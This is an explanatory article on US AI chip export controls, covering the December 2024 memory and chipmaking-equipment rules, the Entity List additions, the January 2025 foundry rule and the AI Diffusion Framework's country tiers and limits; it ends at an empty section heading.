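# The December 2024 Chip Rules and the January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

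## US chip export controls before December 2024 and the officials who ran them

In its last seven weeks, President Joe Biden's administration issued two large sets of export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) hardware. The first, which took effect on 2 December 2024, tightened China's access to chipmaking machines and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The second, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was published in January 2025. It would have extended licensing for advanced AI chips to the whole world and controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework and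 formally removed most of it in November 2026. Both measures built on the Biden administration's chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023.

### Licences, the Entity List and foreign-made goods

These rules all amend the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a given recipient. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS sorts sensitive items under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), such as 3A090, and each number has its own list of destinations for which sellers need a licence. Licence requirements also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign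 country.

Officials judge applications under a review policy that BIS announces in advance. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, so the requirement mainly lets the government see who is buying. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why its case should be an exception, which comes close to a ban.

The Entity List makes the licence requirement depend on the buyer. It names foreign organisations that US officials have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", are acting or may act against US security or foreign policy interests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds organisations by majority vote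 and removes them only by unanimous vote.

A listing affects only items "subject to the EAR", which seriously limits its reach in semiconductors because so much of the industry is outside the United States. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer may never enter the United States. Two legal rules determine when US jurisdiction extends to such goods.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product normally falls outside US control if controlled US parts make up less than a set share of it. BIS can withdraw that allowance for chosen items. A covered US part then stays under control even inside a foreign machine, however small its share. Morrison Foerster describes this as a "see-through" provision.

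The foreign direct product rule can bring a chip with no American parts under US law if its maker relied on American technology, software or tools. There are several versions of the rule, each covering a particular combination of goods and customers. For one to apply, the product must be the direct result of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is the direct result of such technology or software. The product must also be going to a specified country, company or use, and the seller must have "knowledge" of that.

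### The officials and Sullivan's argument

Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo headed the department that issued the rules. Alan Estevez ran its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security. Thea Kendler, Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, oversaw rules and licences, and another assistant secretary, Matthew Axelrod, oversaw enforcement. The BIS press release for the October 2023 rules, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, lists these posts. Estevez also did some of the public explaining, including at *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), an event at CNAS, a Washington think tank, less than three weeks after the first chip rules came out. Below this level, the White House and Commerce staff who worked on the policy included Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan, Saif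 Khan and Chris McGuire.

The best-known statement of the strategy came from the White House on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a speech to a technology summit, included a short passage on export controls but was mostly about investment, talent and alliances. Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He thought this approach no longer suited the times. He said some technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips, were so foundational that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

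His second argument drew on that year's sanctions on Russia, which he said had driven Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He argued that robust and durable controls could therefore not only keep a technology out of the wrong hands but also impose costs on an adversary and, over time, wear down its forces. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, directly linked the speech to the October rules. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls those rules the most expansive export control action in decades.

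The earlier doctrine of a sliding scale meant raising the permitted performance as the technology improved. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, the limit stays fixed and the gap between the permitted chips and the best ones grows. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a buyer held to a fixed limit falls behind by a further factor of about four every three years, unless it can make or obtain something better.

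The argument depends mostly on that proviso, and Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that it will hold for long. They point to Britain's export restrictions on textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from American and continental rivals, and to the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which reportedly built its models with considerable ingenuity and a few thousand second-best Nvidia chips. The textile parallel is loose, because advanced chipmaking depends on a handful of suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists all four among the makers of critical equipment. A few governments can control such a supply chain more tightly than Britain could control spinning machines, but only if they act together.

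### How the rules measure a chip

To draw a line between permitted and controlled chips, BIS needed one number for computing power. It settled on total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the 2 is in the formula because the industry counts this as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets usually count the same way, so in practice the result is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. The formula includes bit length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip gives different results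 at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is an example. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the more powerful version. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. The rate without sparsity is half as high, according to a footnote in another H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024), and BIS counts only that lower rate. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives about 15,800 TPP. The 16-bit figures give the same result, since the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Large quantities of computing power are easier to picture as "H100-equivalents", at about 15,800 TPP each.

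### The October 2022 rules

BIS released the first chip rules on 7 October 2022 as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect without waiting for public comments. Some parts took effect that day and the rest within two weeks. Companies complained about the haste, and BIS later replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

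Earlier controls had depended largely on whether the buyer was a named military user and on what the exporter knew about a product's final use. BIS argued that this was no longer enough, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell which goods were bound for weapons programmes, so the new controls covered China as a whole. BIS named nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and mass surveillance as uses of the computing power it wanted to deny China.

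BIS created ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. 3A090 covered chips that had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The H100 has more than three times that TPP. Licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial. Because foreign factories make many of these chips, BIS added one foreign direct product rule for advanced chips bound for China and another for goods destined for Chinese supercomputers. It also extended an existing rule of this kind to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

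The rule required a licence for certain advanced chipmaking machines. It also required one for any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, if the seller knew it would help make advanced logic or memory chips at a plant in China. Officials reviewed licence applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the US or allied countries.

The restriction on "US persons" was the most unusual part. Americans needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the goods were outside US jurisdiction. Support included shipping goods, arranging shipments and servicing equipment. An American engineer would have needed a licence to maintain a European machine at an advanced Chinese plant, for example. BIS expected the rule as a whole to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, nearly all for chips and computers.

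### The October 2023 revisions

The controls covered only chips that met both conditions in the definition, so Nvidia quickly cut the data exchange rate of its A100 and H100 and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside as basically identical to the originals. The slower links hampered large clusters, where thousands of chips must work together, but did little to reduce each chip's computing power.

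In October 2023 BIS dropped the data exchange condition, kept the 4,800 TPP limit and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. The revised ECCN 3A090 had two grades.

| Grade | A chip falls under it with |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 to 5.92 |

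The density limit stops companies from getting around the TPP limit by selling several small, efficient chips that each stay under it. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of about 6.7 and falls in the top grade. A chip with the same performance on 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and falls in neither grade. Companies could sell data centre chips in the lower grade to China if they notified BIS and the government, after a review of up to 25 days, did not require a licence. The same procedure applied to the most powerful gaming chips, and BIS exempted weaker consumer chips altogether. Nvidia again designed products to fit the limits, and the H20 became the best known of them.

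The revision also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to three groups of countries that BIS treats with caution, except for close partners. BIS kept a presumption of denial for Macau and the 22 arms-embargoed countries, which include China. It adopted a presumption of approval for the other countries in these groups, because it was responding to reports that buyers had diverted chips through third countries and wanted a better view of the trade. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country needed a licence wherever it took delivery. A parallel rule covered more types of chipmaking machine, and BIS added 13 Chinese organisations (two chip developers and their subsidiaries) to the Entity List.

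### What the controls still missed in late 2024

The headquarters test stopped the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies from buying controlled chips, but those subsidiaries and their parent companies could still rent time on chips in data centres that others owned. BIS asked for comments on cloud computing in October 2023 but did not add a specific licence requirement for data centres that serve such customers until November 2026. That requirement starts at 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. The legal status of earlier rentals remains in dispute, and Morrison Foerster finds some of BIS's assertions about them "contestable".

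Smuggling was a different kind of weakness because it was already illegal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and notice when it moves on through a third country, but provide no means of doing either. The 2023 licence list also left out Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which BIS added only in November 2026, citing the risk of diversion.

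The 2022 rules restricted foreign toolmakers less than American ones. They covered American machines and American staff, but a Dutch or Japanese company could still sell many machines it built outside the United States, even with US technology or components, unless its own government stopped it. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reported substantial evidence that China was building extra plants and funding its own toolmakers in response to the controls. Exporters had to know which Chinese plants made advanced chips, and several had asked BIS to publish the names.

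Memory fell outside the chip thresholds because TPP measures calculation, which memory stacks do not perform. A company could therefore buy HBM separately and join it to a Chinese-designed processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that China's own memory makers were producing HBM2, a standard about eight years old, and planned to ship HBM3, the next main generation, by 2026. Chinese designers who wanted memory faster than HBM2 for their AI chips had to get it from abroad.

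## The December 2024 rules on memory, chipmaking equipment and Chinese companies

The package of 2 December 2024 dealt with most of these gaps at once through two regulations, one on products and one on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), that the package aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI for warfare and to impair its effort to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

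### High-bandwidth memory

A processor can calculate only as fast as memory supplies it with data, so an AI chip costing tens of thousands of dollars sits idle much of the time if its memory is slow. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory dies and joining them with vertical connections called through-silicon vias. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supplied HBM in quantity. Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's, bought mostly from Samsung.

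BIS created a new classification, ECCN 3A090.c, based on a measure it calls memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. BIS set the limit by area because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers use more small stacks at little extra cost. The existing foreign direct product rule for advanced chips extends the same requirement to foreign-made HBM, since Samsung and SK Hynix manufacture with American equipment.

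A standard HBM2 stack, for example, has 1,024 data lines carrying 2 gigabits per second each, or 256 gigabytes per second in all. Manufacturers list its dimensions as 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or about 92 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.8, above the limit of 2. HBM3's density is far higher because it has roughly three times the bandwidth on a moderately larger stack. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit.

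Officials presume approval of a licence application if the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and presume denial for all other buyers. Any foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company also needs a licence.

A separate licence exception covers HBM with a density below 3.3, which includes most HBM2 but not later generations. CSIS reports that officials intended this. (CSIS says the country-wide control begins at 3.3, but in the regulation it begins at 2, and 3.3 is the exception's upper limit.) The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site, where a contractor joins memory and processor. The finished product must normally stay below the AI chip thresholds.

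A packaging site run by a company from the United States or a partner country confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them. The exporter cannot make further shipments until it explains any discrepancy of more than 1 per cent, and it must report an unexplained discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

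The control does not cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. BIS judges such a product by its computing power. Nvidia could therefore still legally sell its H20, which used HBM3, in China, while Huawei could no longer legally buy the same memory for its own chips.

### The new definition of advanced memory

China could also make HBM itself, so BIS rewrote its definition of an advanced memory plant. Suppliers need a licence to supply plants that meet this definition. Since 2022, a plant had counted as advanced if it made DRAM, the ordinary working memory used to build HBM, with a "half-pitch" of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch measures how closely a chip's features are spaced. Manufacturers could get around this threshold by stacking dies or using more compact cells.

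In December 2024 BIS replaced the 18-nanometre half-pitch threshold for DRAM with two alternative criteria, a memory cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The area limit corresponds to the old threshold, because a standard DRAM cell covers six squares with sides of one half-pitch. At 18 nanometres, that is 6 × 0.018², or about 0.00194 square micrometres.

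These limits lasted six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that they came from an industry roadmap's theoretical model, and that the cells in real "18-nanometre" memory were larger. In January BIS changed the cell-area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and added a third criterion, more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die. By the same geometry, a cell area of 0.0026 square micrometres corresponds to a half-pitch of nearly 21 nanometres. BIS acknowledged that the change would cover memory plants that the December definition had missed.

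### Tools and software

The package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software. BIS sorted the tools by how closely they are tied to advanced production. Tools used only for advanced chips need a licence for any plant in China. One example is a machine that etches the holes for through-silicon vias, if it can quickly and evenly make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Tools that also have ordinary uses went into two new classifications, 3B993 and 3B994, and whether they need a licence depends mainly on the customer.

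BIS moved seven existing entries into 3B993, including less advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. It decided that these items no longer warranted a licence requirement covering the whole of China, so this part of the package loosened the rules.

Several of the additions deal with multipatterning, in which a plant exposes a layer several times to print finer features than its lithography machine can print in one pass. The Chinese foundry SMIC used multipatterning to make 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, which it could not buy. The controls now cover software for planning the exposures, instruments for aligning them, and know-how that raises a controlled lithography machine's hourly output by more than 1 per cent. BIS also stated that a software licence key needs the same authorisation as the software it unlocks, so a newly listed company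 may be unable to renew a program it already uses.

### The two product rules

American toolmakers had moved production abroad, and their foreign rivals had kept selling to China. BIS responded with two foreign direct product rules. The first covers the most advanced tools going to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The second covers a much longer list of tools when the seller knows that a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is involved.

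A single component can trigger both rules. A tool is covered if it contains a chip made in a plant that uses American equipment. BIS found such equipment so common in chip plants that it presumes any chip meets this test. A seller whose tool contains a chip must therefore resolve a "red flag" before shipping. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, and CSIS observes that the rule could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool made by any company in the world. BIS also set the de minimis level at zero for these tools if they contain a US-origin chip.

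BIS exempted most allied production by letting exporters in 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, sell the advanced tools abroad without a US licence. The exemption does not cover exporters that belong to a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS reasoned that the 33 countries belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal power to restrict the tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33, but a country can gain an exemption for the advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls.

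Suppose a South Korean company builds a through-silicon via etcher near Seoul for a plant in Wuhan. The machine matches the description of a controlled tool, and its control board contains chips, so BIS presumes that American equipment helped to make them. South Korea is not on the list of 33 countries and did not have equivalent controls at the time of the rule. The company therefore needs a US licence to send the machine to China, even if no American worked on it. Officials presume denial if the Wuhan plant is Chinese-owned and makes advanced chips, and decide case by case if it makes only older ones.

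The outcome changes with the exporter, the place of shipment and the tool:

| Exporter and place of shipment | Advanced tool, any plant in China | 3B993 tool, Footnote 5 company |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean company, from South Korea | US licence | US licence |
| Japanese company, from Japan | No US licence under these rules | No US licence under these rules |
| Japanese company's subsidiary, from Malaysia | US licence | US licence |
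| American company's subsidiary, from Malaysia | US licence | US licence |

The rules are designed partly so that a company gains nothing by moving production to a country with weak controls. As the two Malaysian cases show, the American requirement still applies there. CSIS notes that ASML threatened in early 2024 to leave the Netherlands, and thinks the new rules made leaving less attractive.

### Who went on the Entity List

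The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 organisations and changed 14 existing entries. Yicai Global's *The United States has added more than 130 Chinese companies* counts 136 of the additions in China, two in South Korea and one each in Japan and Singapore.

Most of the listed companies are toolmakers, suppliers and their subsidiaries, including Naura, Piotech, Skyverse and the Shanghai arm of ACM Research. BIS said this group helped to develop or make chips for military use. It listed ten others, including SiCarrier and SwaySure, because of the risk that they would help Huawei produce advanced chips. It listed JAC Capital, Wise Road Capital and Wingtech for helping the Chinese government acquire foreign chip companies in order to move them to China.

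Sixteen organisations received the Footnote 5 mark, nine of them new to the list. They include certain SMIC affiliates, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua and the foundry PXW, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Exporters had asked BIS to name the advanced plants, and the listings partly met that request. In January BIS extended the Footnote 5 product rule to any plant, listed or not, that the seller knows makes advanced logic chips or DRAM.

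BIS also published eight red flags for sellers. One is a new customer whose senior engineers used to work for a company on the Entity List. Another is a plant for older chips that is physically connected to a plant for advanced ones. BIS treats the two as a single facility unless the exporter can show otherwise.

The most important company left off the list was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker and one of only two Chinese companies that CSIS thought had a credible path to advanced HBM. BIS did not explain the omission. CSIS attributes it to commercial interests, because CXMT had reportedly raised its capacity from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, which made it a very large buyer of foreign tools. CSIS also cites an unconfirmed report in the trade paper *DigiTimes* that Japan had argued strongly against listing CXMT. The commercial explanation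 is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

BIS did add the other candidate, Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), to the list, with a Footnote 5 designation. But it also made XMC the only company eligible for a new licence exception, which covers plants that do not yet make advanced chips. Suppliers can sell XMC older equipment if they notify BIS 45 days ahead and confirm every year that XMC is not using it to make advanced chips. CSIS calls XMC Huawei's main partner for HBM and doubts that these conditions would stop XMC from converting the equipment later.

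John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Select Committee, shared the concern. In a letter to Raimondo on 4 December, he welcomed the HBM controls and the listing of some Huawei plants. But he wrote that there was "no national security justification" for the loopholes (House China Select Committee, *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules*, 2024), and suggested that industry had too much influence over BIS.

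### The foundry rule of January 2025

These rules did not stop a Chinese designer from ordering AI chips from a foreign foundry under a false name. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had produced AI processors for shell companies acting for Huawei, and in early November 2024 the US government ordered it to stop shipping chips used for AI to China. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of designs with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits, and that a customer could have another company combine several dies later.

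The due diligence rule, published on 16 January 2025, reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data centre chip. The company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is trustworthy. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Others based in Taiwan or certain partner countries also qualified at first if they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS each quarter. From April 2026 they also had to apply for approval, and applying secured their status for only 180 days.
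- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same confirmation.

For chips without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. A 400-square-millimetre die at 90 million per square millimetre comes to 36 billion, so the presumption would stand unless the designer qualified. A foundry can apply this test because it knows its own process and the die's size, even if it has no right to analyse the customer's design files. BIS also added 16 organisations, most of them in China, to the Entity List that month. They include the chip designer Sophgo and several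 related companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### How the officials defended the package

In the December press release, Raimondo called the measures the culmination of a targeted approach, developed with allies, to impair China's ability to make these technologies itself. Sullivan stressed that adversaries kept finding ways around the rules, and promised to keep working with partners. Estevez also described the package as a response to "increasingly sophisticated actors and complex supply chains". Kendler emphasized restraint more, saying the goal was to constrain China "without unduly interfering with the continuing trade of technology".

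Three weeks later Raimondo appeared to undercut all this. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told the *Wall Street Journal* (Ward and Fitch 2024, *Raimondo*). She was arguing that the CHIPS and Science Act, her department's $53 billion programme of subsidies and research funding, "matters more than export controls". *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*, the longer text reposted by Nenni, adds that she still considered the controls important, though little more than "speed bumps".

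Her tone had changed since a year earlier, when *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (Martin, 2023) reported her call for more money for export controls. But a speed bump is still consistent with the press release's aim of "slowing" China. It is harder to reconcile with Estevez's earlier claim, according to CSIS, that the controls would shut down advanced production at SMIC, which they did not do.

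### The criticisms and the evidence so far

The complaint about delay is the best supported. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM controls were likely, and by early August Chinese companies were stockpiling. CXMT had reportedly begun buying equipment for HBM in February. Even after publication, exporters had until 31 December to comply with many of the provisions. BIS said the staggered dates gave companies time to classify their products and prepare. That is reasonable for a rule this complicated, but it does not address the months of warning beforehand. A House inquiry later found that Chinese companies had spent about $38 billion with five leading foreign and American toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, and the December controls could not recover the machines they had already bought.

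Critics and officials disagree about the allied exemptions mainly because they expect different things from other governments. BIS relied on those governments' power to impose controls, but they may not use it. CSIS points out that allies had not restricted sales of components to Chinese toolmakers as the United States had. The Entity List may help, since the Netherlands and Japan have fewer licensing staff and can use the listed names as a guide. The alternative was to apply US law to ASML and Tokyo Electron in their home countries, which would have somewhat weakened the cooperation that the policy needs.

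Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had warned in 2023 that controls would encourage "an ecosystem that's led by competitors". The December package affected companies unevenly. Toolmakers lost customers, but Nvidia could still sell the H20, from which it had at one point expected $12 billion of Chinese revenue in 2024, while its Chinese competitors lost their legal source of modern HBM. Nvidia's advantage was brief. The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer.

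Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance is harder to test, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. China's leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so not all of the later investment is a reaction to the controls. The controls clearly limited output. CSIS reports that SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month but was making only tens of thousands in late 2024. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips rather than money.

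The first official figure after the package came in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By comparison, Nvidia had once forecast sales of over a million H20s in China in 2024, though the H20 is a weaker processor than Huawei's best. In September 2025 Huawei announced an AI chip for early 2026 with HBM of its own design. The announcement showed that the memory ban had not stopped China from developing its own HBM, but Huawei did not disclose production volumes, which the December rules were meant to restrict.

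Much also depends on the advisory opinions BIS gives in answer to companies' questions. BIS rarely publishes these opinions and generally decides them without the other departments. An opinion that a plant does not make advanced chips can allow companies to sell it a wide range of equipment. Industry sources told CSIS that such opinions had considerably expanded legal tool sales to China.

### China's retaliation and what remains in force

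China responded on 3 December 2024, the day after the package, by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium is used in radio and power chips, germanium in fibre optics and infrared lenses, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China dominates world production of all three, and they are difficult to replace quickly, so the ban exposed a weakness in the American position. It replaced a 2023 licensing system for gallium and germanium. China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

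A week after the package, Chinese regulators also opened an anti-monopoly investigation into Nvidia. CSIS regards it as thinly veiled retaliation, and foreign officials said Chinese diplomats had privately admitted that earlier cases of this kind were retaliatory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the December rules separately from the AI Diffusion Framework, so the HBM control, both foreign direct product rules and the new Entity List entries stayed in force after the Framework was shelved in May 2025. The foundry rule was also a separate regulation. BIS later issued a rule correcting the licence requirement that the foundry rule had added to ECCN 3A090.

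## How the January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework was meant to work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The bureau's earlier chip rules had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China, while the Framework dealt with large numbers of chips everywhere else. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns in its preamble that advanced AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Training such a model takes thousands of advanced chips, so a government that controls where the chips go can influence who trains one.

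Officials also saw reasons to export the chips, though any export of an advanced model, or of the chips to make one, carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to an ally. Foreign companies need chips to find uses for AI that American companies would miss, and American developers may need data centres abroad to stay ahead. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails." BIS settled on keeping the largest training clusters in low-risk countries and letting the weights of the most advanced models leave the United States only for secure sites. People elsewhere could still use those models over the internet, without new restrictions.

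The rule took effect on the day BIS issued it, but exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and data centres had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS shelved the rule before either deadline.

### A worldwide licence requirement with exceptions

BIS began by requiring a licence to send top-grade chips (ECCN 3A090.a), or computers containing them, to any country. It widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip made in Taiwan with American tools and sold to Brazil would have come under US law.

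Most of the rest of the rule consists of exceptions. Chips in the lower grade, 3A090.b, still needed a licence only for a shorter list of countries. Sellers could send gaming chips to most of the world without a licence, and the existing notification procedure still applied to Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and companies based in them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that weaker chips such as the H20 did not count towards the new quantity limits either. Another exception protected supply chains by letting a private company that assembles servers in Mexico, for example, receive chips without a licence and without using up Mexico's share, if it kept count of them and did not use them to train models.

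How much a buyer could get depended mainly on which of three groups its country was in. Commentators usually call these groups "tiers", though the regulation does not use the word. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares them to classes of travel on a train that China cannot board.

### The listed partners and the arms-embargoed countries

BIS named 18 partners besides the United States. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said their governments had measures against diversion, and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests.

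Companies based in these places could buy any number of chips for use there without a licence. Each buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training a model covered by the new weight control. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

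The exception depended on the parent company's home country as well as the data centre's location. An Indian company's data centre in Germany would have needed a licence, although officials would have granted it by default.

For Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and companies based in them, BIS kept the existing presumption of denial.

### Limits for everyone else

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 countries between these groups. Buyers in these countries, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit.

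| Way of buying | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| With a licence, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gives assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Nationally validated company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Nationally validated company, per country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

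The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were for fewer than 1,700 chips. Universities and hospitals could place orders of this size without a licence, and their purchases did not count against their country's allocation. The limit applied to a buyer's total purchases in a calendar year, and BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

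This limit would have been hard to enforce because sellers would have relied mainly on buyers' own certificates that they were still under it. Thirty shell companies that hid their common owner could have bought about 51,000 H100s in one year, more than a country's three-year allocation. BIS would have received copies of the certificates and advance notice of any shipment of at least 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), but it would still have had to find out who owned the buyers.

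Buyers who wanted more chips had to apply for a licence and attach a purchase order. Officials would presume approval until the country had used up its 790 million TPP, and then refuse further applications. Every country had the same allocation, so India got no more than Iceland. The allocation covered chips licensed from 2025 on, and a country got capacity back when chips failed or left the country. BIS measured computing power, not the number of chips, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 would use up twice as much of the allocation.

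A government could get up to double the allocation by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House said such agreements would also cover clean energy and the partner country's export controls. BIS included in the regulation a list of countries with agreements, but the list was still empty.

The text was unclear about companies from the listed partners that lacked validated status and wanted to build in one of these 120 or so countries. One provision gave them a presumption of approval wherever they built, while the next applied the country allocation to every shipment into these countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supports the stricter reading, since it counts any chips licensed to an unvalidated company against the host country's allocation.

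### National and universal validated status

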